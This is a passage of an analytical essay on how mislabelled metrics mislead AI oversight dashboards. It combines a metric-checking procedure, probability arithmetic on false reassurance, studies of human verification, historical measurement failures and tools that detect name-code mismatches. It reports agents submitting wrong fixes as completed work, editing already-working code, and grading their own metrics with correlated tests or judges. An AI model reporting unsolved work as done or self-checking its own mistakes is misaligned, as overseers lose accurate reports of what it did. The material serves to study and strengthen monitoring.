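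### Eight questions between a record and a claim

Bosch proposes a procedure called the Telemetry-to-Claim Gate, which a team would go through before using a number to evaluate or redesign a system. It has eight checks. Four of them, on unit, population, time window and denominator, also belong to the definition of any metric. The others concern where the records came from and whether they support the name. Mistral's "verification rate" of 0.9 percent in the calculator study makes a good test case:

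| Check | Question | Answer for Mistral's verification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | What created the records? | The software that ran the agents |
| Unit | What does one record stand for? | One run on one problem |
| Construct | What is the number meant to describe? | Whether the model checks the calculator's results |
| Population | Which cases does it cover? | 500 school-level math problems, twice each |
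| Window | What stretch of time or activity does it cover? | A whole run, up to 50 steps |
| Denominator | Out of how many? | 660 runs, after 340 ended in server errors |
| Validation | What independent evidence supports the reading? | Very little: blind annotators of pilot traces agreed poorly with the detector |
| Sensitivity | Would other reasonable choices change the result? | Yes: counting quiet corrections would raise it sharply |

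The team then records a decision about the claim. In the audit, treating files as sessions failed the unit check, and Bosch marked session length as "not identifiable". The claim about long sessions reached the last check, which reduced the number of files it covered from 87 to 41. The anomaly rate failed the validation check, so Bosch kept the number but renamed it. *Telemetry-to-Claim Gate* gives only this audit as an example of the procedure in use, so it is unclear whether the procedure would help other teams catch mismatches.

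Mistral's rate would also fail on validation, but renaming it would fix most of the problem. "Share of runs with a repeated calculation" describes what the code detects and leaves readers to decide whether a repeat means the model was checking its work or was stuck.

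## What mislabelled metrics do to oversight dashboards

A wrong metric can pass from a dashboard into scores, reports and automatic decisions under the same name. In the earlier example, the metric counts tasks with the status "failed", but the log labels failures "error", so the count is always zero.

### From the code to a decision

Suppose the metric appears on a panel called "failed tasks", and the team has set an alert for more than 50 failures a day. The metric reads zero, so the alert never goes off. The zero also feeds into an "agent health" score, which averages five parts that each run from 0 to 100. The other four parts average 70, and an accurate count of failures would make the fifth 40, for a score of (4 × 70 + 40) / 5 = 64. The false zero makes the fifth part 100 instead, which raises the score to 76. If the team pauses its agents whenever the score falls below 70, these agents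 keep running.

A combined score can also draw attention away from its parts. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), participants chose between answers from language models, sometimes with a display of the quality metrics each answer violated. Participants came to use the total number of violations as a quick but unreliable way to choose.

At the end of the week, a language model writes a report with the sentence "There were no failed tasks." A manager who reads it sees neither the log nor the filter. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) illustrates how convincing such reports can be. An analyst asks an AI to look for a change in pupils' reading proficiency. The scores from before 2023 use a different scale and a different cut-off for "proficient", and the AI finds a jump that comes from the change of scale. It presents the jump with all the usual statistical diagnostics,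 so the result looks just like a valid analysis.

Tracing a number to its source catches only some errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, advises readers to ask which run produced a number, not just whether the number can be found. In its test sample, an automatic checker could confirm 23 percent of claims with over 90 percent precision, and most of the others were also traceable. But tracing would not catch the zero in the weekly report, because it does come from the metric called "failed tasks".

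Software makes some decisions from metrics that no one reads. The team's software might give agents wider permissions after two weeks without a reported failure, and this metric would meet that condition no matter how often the agents failed.

### What a green panel is worth

A wrong metric can cause a false alarm by turning a panel red when nothing is wrong. It can also cause false reassurance by keeping the panel green during a fault or by giving a stuck agent credit for checking its work, as with the "verified" label.

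Suppose serious faults occur on 5 percent of days. A sound metric turns red on 90 percent of the faulty days and 5 percent of the healthy ones. A mislabelled metric measures something unrelated to the faults and turns red on 5 percent of all days. Over 10,000 days, the panels would look like this:

| | Sound metric: red | Sound metric: green | Unrelated metric: red | Unrelated metric: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
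| Faulty days | 450 | 50 | 25 | 475 |
| Healthy days | 475 | 9,025 | 475 | 9,025 |
| Chance of a fault | 48.6% | 0.55% | 5% | 5% |

The chance of a fault on a green day follows from Bayes' rule:

P(fault | green) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

Here *p* is the share of days with a fault, *s* is the share of faulty days on which the panel turns red, and *a* is the share of healthy days on which it turns red. For the unrelated metric, *s* equals *a*, and the formula reduces to *p*.

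When the panel is green, the chance of a fault is therefore 0.55 percent if the metric is sound. If the metric is unrelated to the fault, the chance is 5 percent, which is about nine times as high and the same as with no panel. A team that dropped other checks because it had the panel is then worse off than before.

When both panels are green, they look the same. Over time, the panel with the unrelated metric looks slightly better, because it is green on 95 percent of days, compared with 91 percent for the panel with the sound metric. Few people would notice the difference, which is one or two red days a month instead of about three.

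### Why false reassurance lasts longer

A red panel gives people a reason to investigate. They find a fault on about half of the red days with the sound metric, but on only one in twenty with the unrelated one, so a team that records its alarms can discover that the metric is wrong. Bob found the error in `retry_depth` within twenty minutes because 117 retries made no sense. But a team may also respond to false alarms by raising the threshold, which makes false reassurance more likely.

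A green panel gives nobody a reason to investigate. If a fault continues and each day's reading is independent, the sound panel turns red after 1.1 days on average. The unrelated panel takes an average of 20 days and turns red only by chance, while the "failed tasks" panel never turns red.

People also look harder for errors when a result surprises them. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this in *There must be an error here!* with 1,036 candidates for research positions at the World Bank. The candidates first read about six trials in which teaching adapted to pupils' level had raised test scores. They then analyzed invented data from a similar trial in two states.

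The data used 99 to mark a missing test score, as the accompanying notes explained. Treating the 99s as real scores made the program appear to raise scores by about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and lower them by about 0.16 in the other. Without the 99s, the effect was close to zero in both. The researchers randomly chose which state each candidate analyzed first. Candidates were almost 20 percent more likely to catch the error when it produced the unexpected, negative result.

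The experiment compared expected results with unexpected ones, and on most dashboards people expect green. A metric that is wrong from the first day can lead people to expect the wrong value, since another zero looks normal after a month of zeros. The candidates were also checking their own code in a job test, so they had more access to the code and more motivation to check it than most dashboard readers have.

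Readers who doubt a number on a dashboard may have nobody to report it to. *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 dashboard experts from 14 countries. Five complained of a lack of feedback from their dashboards' users. Seven said that AI-generated charts look convincing but are hard to verify. One of the seven recalled a mock-up in which the AI had written a wrong figure directly into the code, and a chart that listed the months alphabetically.

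### Whether readers question the numbers

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, measured how well people spot wrong figures. In one experiment, 90 people with jobs related to data analysis rated ten chatbot statements about visitors to an online shop. Four were wrong. Two of these misreported a correct calculation, and the other two came from an analysis that left out a filter. For example, the chatbot reported that 45 percent of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but the figure covered all ages.

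Each participant saw one of three displays. The average ratings, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), were:

| Display | Wrong statements | Correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | +1.63 | +1.11 |
| Statements with code and its output | +0.03 | +2.40 |
| Statements with the steps of the analysis, and errors marked in red | −2.17 | +2.79 |

People who saw only the statements, as most dashboard readers do, rated the wrong ones at least as accurate as the correct ones. Seeing the code helped, even though 16 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never programmed. But it didn't make them wary of the chatbot. They rated its overall reliability at 1.80, compared with 0.77 among people who saw the errors marked.

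The display had already marked the errors, so the low rating of −2.17 partly measures whether people believe a warning. It does not show that they found the errors by following the steps. A dashboard with a mislabelled metric gives no such warning.

People may check less than they report. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered the question about checking AI output said they do so at least sometimes. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed novices making charts with ChatGPT. The charts averaged 2.4 design flaws, and some participants voiced doubts about the AI's accuracy, but the researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data.

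Experts who work with their own data check an AI's work more. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an AI tool from Anthropic, to analyze their own tissue data. All ten inspected images to assess its work, and four opened their data or results in a separate viewer. This took effort: one biologist got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Dashboard readers usually have neither the original data nor as much knowledge of it. Effort also affects how much people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work.

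Other experiments show that people do not always believe machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (AbdElazim, Islam and Milani, 2026) also found limited deference among 51 people asked to fill in a teacher's missing level of education. An automated model recommended "high school", an unlikely answer for a teacher.

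In both experiments, the bad advice contradicted a judgement that participants had already made, whereas a green panel usually doesn't contradict anything the viewer already thinks. *What is Human in Judgment?* also measured only how often people followed wrong advice, not how often they failed to act because no warning came, which is the error a green panel makes more likely.

AbdElazim and colleagues found that people tend to flag valid data because of how it looks, such as an education level written in capitals as "BACHELORS". Readers who treat odd formatting as a sign of error may be less suspicious of a wrong number in a tidy dashboard panel.

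Surveys of trust do not show whether the trust is justified. *Beyond Adoption Intention* (2026) reports that business professionals in Vietnam who had more trust in AI-supported dashboards also gave higher ratings of decision quality. They were rating their own decisions, so people misled by a panel that wrongly showed green could have given the same answers.

### Complete, consistent and wrong

An accurate count can also give false reassurance if its name implies more than the count measures. This often happens when a metric records an action instead of its result. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a light showed that the command to close a valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. Similarly, a metric for a coding agent might count submitted code changes as working fixes.

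Mehta (2026) compared the two in *Confident and Wrong*. Four models each attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. Another 750 runs tested different instructions.

| Model | Runs with a submission | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five submissions and no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
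| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted a change in every run but solved the task in 44 percent of them. A panel called "completed tasks" that counted submissions would show 100 percent for GPT-5 and rank Gemini last, although Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5.

A team without tests for each task might repeat a run and check whether the results agree. That would not have exposed the 19 tasks on which GPT-5 submitted a wrong change in all five runs. In one task, a program converted certain data to another type without warning, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. It submitted a change in all five runs, and none of the changes worked. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

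Mehta reports that an agent's wrong changes from repeated attempts at the same task were far more alike than changes from different tasks. This is weaker evidence of a fixed misunderstanding than it sounds, because any two such attempts are likely to edit the same code.

Instructions made little difference. GPT-5 solved 46 percent of tasks when it had to state its understanding of the bug before editing, and 44 percent when it had to write a failing test first. Mehta also gave the models reports of bugs that were already fixed, and in 60 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model, they edited the working code anyway. A count of submissions would include all these needless edits.

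Newer models have been released since, so these rates do not describe current agents. Some of the rejected changes may also have been correct, because OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found many tests that reject working solutions. Such tests could partly explain why no model solved eight of the tasks.

### Several panels, one function

Several green panels seem to be stronger evidence than one. If three panels have the error rates of the sound metric above and their errors are independent, all three stay green on only 0.1 percent of faulty days (0.1³), and the chance of a fault when all three are green is 0.006 percent.

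Panels called "success rate", "cost per success" and "time to success" may all use one function to decide which tasks succeeded. If that function determines their color, they turn red and green together, so three green panels mean a 0.55 percent chance of a fault, the same as one green panel. If the function measures something unrelated to the faults, the chance stays at 5 percent.

Most cases lie between full independence and complete overlap. A standard formula gives the number of independent sources that *k* sources are worth, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

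*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With no correlation, the result is *k*. If one function feeds every panel, *r* is 1 and the result is also 1, however many panels there are.

The formula also applies to language models that check each other's work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a separate panel of ten models was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

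### When one agent writes everything

The same agent can also write both a metric and the checks on it. An agent that counts closed duplicates as fixed bugs may repeat that mistake in the metric, its test, its description and a weekly summary. Suppose the test, the description and the summary each have a 50% chance of exposing the mistake. One mistake in eight gets past all three if those chances are independent, compared with half if the three always succeed or fail together.

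Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect for ordinary code. They collected faulty programs written by five models and kept those whose faults were harder to detect. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same session as the faulty code or in a new session with only the task description. The tests caught about 14 percent of the faults when written in the same session and 25 percent when written in a new one. Both sets of tests ran more than 95 percent of the lines of code on average, so a "test coverage" panel would have looked equally good for either.

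*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports the same problem with 11 models and 318 pieces of Java code containing real bugs. One function was supposed to compare two texts by their content, but it treated "abc" as different from the same three letters stored in another form. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, so the test would pass while the bug remained and fail once someone fixed it.

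Despite these results, models can write tests that find faults when they have good information about what the code should do. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a model with relevant context from the project caught 69 percent of 29 real bugs, while existing human-written tests caught 17.2 percent. The comparison favors the model because the human tests were general-purpose.

Having a different model write the tests or review the metric removes only part of the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one large collection of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models agreed more often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a checking model flags nothing when it agrees with the model it checks, whether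 both are right or both are wrong. A reviewing model that also counts duplicates as fixed bugs would approve the metric.

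## Earlier failures in data and monitoring systems

The five cases below all date from before coding agents wrote metrics. In each one, an official inquiry, a company or researchers later worked out what a number was supposed to mean and what it actually recorded.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, had a relief valve that opened when pressure in the cooling system rose too high. After the valve stuck open about a year before the accident, a light was installed in the control room, and operators relied on it to know whether the valve had closed.

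The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. A working valve closes when it loses power, so the light would nearly always have been right. It could mislead only when the valve stuck open, which was apparently the problem it was installed to detect.

On 28 March 1979, shortly after 4 a.m., several pumps stopped, the pressure rose and the valve opened. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators assumed that it had shut because the light showed that the power was off. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of all the water in the system, escaped through the valve and another outlet.

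Other instruments pointed to an open valve. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe meant the valve was open. The pipe reached 285°F, but it had been hot for weeks, and operators blamed a slight leak. The shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F and thought the extra heat came from the valve's brief opening. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signaled high water in the reactor building, but more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident.

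Soon after 6 a.m., a representative of the reactor's supplier asked in a conference call whether anyone had shut a backup valve. The operators shut it at 6:22. The Commission could not establish whether the question prompted them. One operator testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested shutting the valve, and that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

The light was only one cause of the damage. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system was too full. The President's Commission concluded that the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps.

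The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to show the position of such valves in the control room, according to its *Task II.D*. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, evaluated acoustic sensors that detect open valves. They are mounted on the outside of the valve or nearby pipes, where escaping steam is much louder than the usual background noise. These sensors respond to the flow, so they work regardless of the command the valve has received.

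The control room had other problems with names. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, counted 800 changes that operators had made to the labels on its controls and displays. Some controls were labeled "Emerg. Inject. Flow", but the emergency procedures referred to the same equipment only by valve number.

### Facebook's average viewing time

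Facebook gave publishers and advertisers a metric called "average duration of video viewed". It was meant to be the total time people spent watching a video divided by the number of people who played it, according to exchange4media's *Facebook apologizes for "overstated" video metric* (2016).

Techdirt's *Facebook Video Metrics Crossed The Line* (2016) explains that Facebook counted "plays" and "views" separately. A "play" was any start of a video, including one that started automatically while someone scrolled past. A "view" was a play that lasted at least three seconds. The code divided the watching time from all plays by the number of views.

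Suppose a video gets ten plays, four of 1 second and six of 10 seconds. The total is 4 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 64 seconds.

- The intended formula gives 64 / 10 = 6.4 seconds.
- Facebook's formula gives 64 / 6 = 10.7 seconds.

The second result is longer than any of the ten plays, so it cannot be their average. An advertiser who saw only that result, without the ten durations, could not have spotted the error.

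Fortune (2016) quotes Scott Klein of the news organization ProPublica, who wrote that "not counting video views under three seconds seems defensible". That would be a fair defense of a metric that left short plays out of both the total time and the count, which would give 60 / 6 = 10 seconds. Facebook's formula left short plays out of the count but included their seconds in the total. No reasonable definition of an average does that, so this was a name-code mismatch and not just an unusual choice. The two calculations are easy to confuse. An Associated Press report, *Facebook apologizes to advertisers for counting error* (2016), described Facebook's calculation as leaving out the times of short plays, which would have given 10 seconds.

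The size of the error varied from video to video. If *T* is the total time, *N* the number of plays and *V* the number of views, the reported average was too high by a factor of

(*T* / *V*) / (*T* / *N*) = *N* / *V*

One advertiser suggested that the overstatement reached 80 percent in some cases, according to Advanced Television's *Facebook admits exaggerated video stats* (2016). An overstatement that large requires 1.8 total plays for every play that lasted at least three seconds, so about 44 percent of plays must have ended sooner. The error therefore inflated the figures more for videos that people scrolled past than for videos they kept watching.

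The error lasted about two years. Facebook found it itself, roughly a month before it became widely known in September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the company corrected the calculation, replaced the old metric with new ones, and said the error had not affected advertisers' bills.

Two months later, Facebook's *An Update on Metrics and Reporting* (2016) announced changes to other metrics. A page's "organic reach" had counted people as soon as Facebook placed a post in their feed, but would now count them only if the post appeared on their screen. Facebook expected this to lower reported reach by 20 percent on average. The metric kept its name, so a page owner who missed the notice could have mistaken the drop for a loss of audience.

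### JPMorgan's risk model

Value at Risk is a standard estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period, such as the daily loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one day in twenty. In 2012, JPMorgan's chief investment office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The office had switched to a new Value at Risk model while building up these positions.

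The model used a spreadsheet to calculate relative changes in default rates, which are estimates of how likely borrowers are to stop paying. The person who built it meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead. If *a* is the old rate and *b* the new one, the two formulas are:

Intended: (*b* − *a*) / [(*a* + *b*) / 2] = 2(*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*)

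Calculated: (*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*)

The spreadsheet divides the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so its result is always half the intended one. If a rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, the intended formula gives 1 / 2.5, or 40 percent, and the spreadsheet gives 1 / 5, or 20 percent.

Halving every change also halves the standard deviation of the changes, a common measure of volatility, so the rates would have seemed half as volatile as they were. The estimated risk of a simple position whose value moved in proportion to one such rate would also have been half as large. The effect on the office's whole portfolio is harder to work out, because its Value at Risk also depended on other inputs and the model had other errors. According to Treasury & Risk (2013), the bank's own report concluded that the formula error had lowered the Value at Risk.

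The spreadsheet's output would have passed many casual checks. Increases still appeared as increases, large changes appeared larger than small ones, and a chart of the results would have had the correct shape, though its scale would have been wrong.

JPMorgan used the model for only a few months. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that a risk committee had approved it. A US Senate subcommittee, quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, found that parts of the model were untested and that staff had to upload trading data by hand every day. The man who ran the model had also developed it, at the request of the manager whose portfolio it measured.

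The bank found the formula error when it examined the model after the losses, and it went back to its earlier model. Both models called their result Value at Risk, so a fall in that number could come from the switch rather than from safer investments. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* mentions concerns that the bank had not adequately disclosed its risks when it changed the calculation.

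### England's count of COVID-19 deaths

During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Public Health England (PHE), then the country's public health agency, published a daily number of deaths. PHE checked everyone who had tested positive against health service records, death registrations and other sources, and counted those who had died, whatever the cause and however long after the test. Many people understood the figure as the number of people the disease had killed.

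In *Behind the headlines* (2020), a post now on the blog of its successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), PHE said it chose this method in April 2020 to avoid underestimating deaths. The method was also quick, because nobody had to judge why a person had died. The total remained below the number of death certificates that mentioned COVID-19, so the count was not too high overall.

Public Health England's (PHE) count of COVID-19 deaths became less accurate as people recovered, because it included people on its list of cases who later died of something else. *Why no-one can ever recover from COVID-19 in England* (Loke and Heneghan, 2020) estimated that about 80,000 patients, many of them old, had left hospital and were still on the list. If one in twenty of them died of other causes within a year, the count would rise by about 11 a day even after the epidemic had ended. This is semantic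 drift caused by a change in the mix of people on the list.

Loke and Heneghan, academics outside PHE, noticed the problem in July by comparing several sources. England was reporting more than 100 deaths on several days a week, while Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had days with none. Deaths in English hospitals had fallen to an average of 19 a day. The Office for National Statistics, which compiles death registrations, had recorded fewer deaths from all causes than usual for three weeks. Loke and Heneghan pointed out that PHE's count would include a recovered patient who was run over by a bus three months later.

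The health secretary ordered a review the next day. On 12 August, about four months after PHE had adopted the old method, the UK's four nations agreed to count deaths within 28 days of a positive test. *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths* (Heneghan and Oke, 2020) reports that the change reduced England's total from 42,072 to 36,695 (13 percent) and the number for July from 2,086 to 574 (72 percent). The error was therefore modest in the total, but it had badly distorted the recent trend, which people were using to judge whether the epidemic was over.

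The new rule had a cost. In PHE's review of deaths up to 3 August, the 28-day limit excluded 4,219 deaths, and 2,295 of these had COVID-19 on the death certificate. It therefore removed more deaths that doctors had linked to the disease than deaths they had not. (The change cut the published total by 5,377, and the blog post does not explain why this is so much more than 4,219.)

No other limit would have separated the two groups cleanly. According to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020), the certificate mentioned COVID-19 for 73 percent of deaths 29 to 42 days after the test, 48 percent of deaths 43 to 60 days after it, and about 30 percent of later deaths. PHE therefore added a second count, which included all deaths within 60 days of the test and later deaths if the certificate mentioned COVID-19. This count was only 1,668 lower than the old total.

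The names changed along with the formulas. The UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths* describes the main figure as deaths "within 28 days" of a positive test. Readers could still disagree with the time limit, but they could now see it without looking for a technical note.

### Different ROUGE scores under one name

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how many words or phrases an automatic summary shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A reader who sees two ROUGE-1 scores would expect them to be calculated the same way.

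Two software packages can give different scores for the same texts under the same metric name. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating text about scientific citations, reported that its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores rose by about 3 points when one ROUGE package was replaced with another. The main reason was stemming, which reduces words to a common root before comparing them. Only one of the packages did this by default.

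Suppose the reference is "agents write metrics" and the summary is "the agent writes metrics". Without stemming, the two share only the word "metrics", so the summary covers one of the reference's three words, or 33 percent. With stemming, "agent" matches "agents" and "writes" matches "write", so it covers all three. Both methods are reasonable ways to compare texts, but it is a mistake to compare a new system's score from one package with an older system's score from the other and treat the 3-point difference as progress.

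Ganesan (2018), in *ROUGE 2.0*, compared a new version of the software with the original package and found that the original seemed to add 1 to all counts for phrases of two or more words, which the published formula does not mention. If the original adds 1 to both the matches and the total, a summary that shares none of a reference's nine word pairs scores 1/10, or 10 percent, instead of zero. Ganesan could not tell whether the addition was deliberate and left it out of the new version, so the two packages give different scores for the same texts.

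Ganesan cites work from 2003 for the original package, and *CiteBench* still found discrepancies between packages nearly two decades later. Both discoveries came from people who ran a second implementation for their own reasons. *CiteBench* recommended that researchers state which package and settings they used, in effect adding those details to the metric's name. It did not propose a single correct version.

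### What the cases have in common

| Case | How long the error lasted | How it made things look | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve light | 2 hours 22 minutes | Valve closed | Disputed |
| Viewing time | About two years | Videos held attention longer | Facebook's own discovery |
| Value at Risk | A few months | Investments less risky | A review after heavy losses |
| COVID-19 deaths | Up to four months | Epidemic more deadly | Comparison with other death counts |
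| ROUGE | Years | Depends on the package | Comparison of packages |

The wrong values were all believable. The operators expected the valve to be closed a few seconds after the pressure fell, and 100 deaths a day had been normal in England only weeks earlier. Facebook's averages could be impossible, but only someone with the durations of individual plays could tell.

Outsiders found both the problem with England's count and the differences between ROUGE packages by comparing a number with a second source. Facebook and JPMorgan found their own errors. JPMorgan found its error only after losing billions, although it had more reason and opportunity than any outsider to check the spreadsheet.

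A second source is not enough if people have learned to ignore it. At Three Mile Island, the drain pipe's temperature correctly indicated the problem, but the operators were used to high readings. The plant's procedures called for closing the backup valve when the pipe passed 130°F. The President's Commission found that nobody had done so, although the pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks. Closing the valve would have stopped the leak and made a high reading a useful warning again.

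The five corrections also took different forms. After Three Mile Island, control rooms got a new kind of measurement. Facebook changed the formula, and JPMorgan withdrew the model. PHE changed both the formula and the name. The *CiteBench* team asked for more precise names but left the packages unchanged. Correcting the name is enough when the calculation is useful and readers have only misunderstood it. Renaming JPMorgan's formula would not have helped, because nobody wanted a number that was half the relative change.

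These cases are famous because the errors were discovered and mattered to many people. They can't show how long a typical error lasts, and they leave out errors that nobody ever found. Five cases chosen for their prominence are also too few to conclude that flattering errors last longer than alarming ones, even though England's count drew criticism within months and Facebook's average lasted for two years.

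### How far the comparison with coding agents goes

An agent could easily make the same mistakes. Facebook's code used the wrong denominator, PHE's rule had no time limit, and the valve light showed a command instead of its result. At JPMorgan, the man who developed the model also ran it, which resembles an agent writing both a metric and its only test.

An agent can add metrics much faster than people do by hand, so wrong ones can appear more often even if the error rate is the same. Suppose that 5 percent of new metrics are wrong, whoever writes them. A team that adds two metrics a month by hand will get a wrong one about every ten months. If an agent adds two a day, the team will get one about every ten days. Even if the agent had half the error rate, the team would get a wrong metric about every 20 days and would have much less time to examine each one.

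An agent's metrics also have fewer readers. Thousands of advertisers used Facebook's average, and the public followed England's COVID-19 figures, so many people might notice something odd. England's figures could also be compared with those of its neighbors, which counted the same thing differently. A metric such as Bob's `retry_depth` may have one reader and no counterpart, so a team that wants a second source usually has to create one.

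It is also harder to find out what an agent meant to calculate. JPMorgan could call the division by the sum an error because it knew the modeler had intended to divide by the average. An agent may leave only a short description, and its later explanations are not always reliable. Without a written definition, a reviewer may be unable to tell a mistake from an unusual choice, just as Ganesan could not tell why the original ROUGE package added 1.

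A team with an agent is better off in other ways. It can usually read the code its agent wrote and the history of every change. Advertisers could not see Facebook's formula, and the operators at Three Mile Island could not tell from the panel what the light was connected to. If the team has kept the raw events, it can also recompute old values. Bob found and repaired `retry_depth` on the day it added the panel, whereas the NRC was still clarifying its requirement for valve indicators in November 1980, about 20 months after the accident.

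But readable code helps only if someone reads it. Researchers had been able to inspect the ROUGE packages for years, but the difference in stemming still surprised the *CiteBench* team when it swapped one package for the other.

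## Finding a mismatch by reading the code

A person can check a metric by reading its code and comparing what it computes with what the metric's name and description lead people to expect. This may take a few minutes for one metric, but a team with hundreds may want a program to do the first reading. Researchers built such programs long before language models could do the job, and their results show why the job is hard.

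### Rules for misleading names

Venera Arnaoudova and colleagues coined the term "linguistic antipatterns" for common conflicts between the name of something in code and its type, behavior or comments. *IDEAL* (Peruma, Arnaoudova and Newman, 2021) presents a tool that looks for the 17 original patterns and two new ones. One rule flags a function that returns nothing even though its name starts with "get". Another flags a function that returns something other than true or false even though its name starts with "is", and a third flags a variable that has a singular name but holds a list.

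Peruma and colleagues checked 2,019 of the tool's warnings in four open-source projects. Its precision, the share of warnings that are right, averaged 75 percent across the 19 patterns but varied widely. All 101 warnings about "get" functions that return nothing were right. When the tool looked for words with opposite meanings in a function's comment and its name or type, only 13 of 112 warnings were right.

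Rules like these would miss most wrong metrics because they mainly check the name against the type of the result and hardly check the calculation. A function named `success_rate` that returns a number passes no matter what it divides by.

### Detectors that learned from other code

Later detectors learned from large collections of code which names usually go with which kind of function. *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, the newest from 2022. One finds functions with similar code and compares their names. The other four generate a name for the code and flag the existing name as wrong if the two share too few words.

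Earlier tests had used equal numbers of good and bad names. On such a mix, 53 to 56 percent of the five detectors' warnings were correct, little better than the 50 percent they would get by flagging every name. Wang and colleagues then tested the detectors on a more realistic set from 430 Java projects, with 2,443 bad names and 1,296,743 good ones. On this set, between 0.3 and 0.5 percent of their warnings were correct.

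The detectors had not got worse. One of them, MNire, flagged 92 percent of the bad names and 71 percent of the good ones in both tests. With nearly 1.3 million good names, that means about 920,000 false alarms and about 2,250 correct warnings.

The realistic test is probably too harsh. When two of the researchers read 383 of the supposedly good names, they judged 17 to be bad. If that share holds for the whole set, about 57,000 bad names in it are counted as good. If MNire flags these as often as the known bad names, its true precision is about 6 percent, which is still far too low to be useful. About a third of the known bad names were also only less specific than the developers wanted, such as `getAddress` for a function that returns a destination address. That name reasonably describes what the code does, so it isn't a mismatch.

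Counting shared words caused many of the false alarms, because the four detectors that generate names treat "accept" and "receive" as different, although either might suit the same function. The generated names were also often poor. Wang and colleagues looked at 314 bad names that one detector had correctly flagged and found that it had generated the name the developers later chose in only 62 cases.

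### Separating omissions from errors

Language models can explain in a sentence what a function does, so they don't need to count words. But if someone simply asks a model to find inconsistencies between code and its documentation, it finds them nearly everywhere. A short description always leaves something out, and the model reports each missing detail.

Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *DocPrism*, built a tool that separates what is incomplete from what is incorrect. It works in four steps:

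1. The tool gives a language model one function and its documentation.
2. The model summarizes the documentation and then the code.
3. The model answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the documentation describes something that the code doesn't do, whether the code implements the documentation correctly, and whether the code does anything that the documentation leaves out. For each problem, it quotes the relevant lines and explains the conflict.
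4. An ordinary program deletes everything the model listed under the third question and shows the rest to a developer, with the conflicting lines highlighted.

In one project, DocPrism flagged a function named `getRootCollectionsCount`. Its documentation defines the count as the highest index plus 1, but the code returns just the highest index. If the numbering starts at zero, three collections have the indexes 0, 1 and 2, and the function returns 2. If it starts at one, the code gives the right count and the documentation is wrong. DocPrism leaves it to the developer to decide which one to correct.

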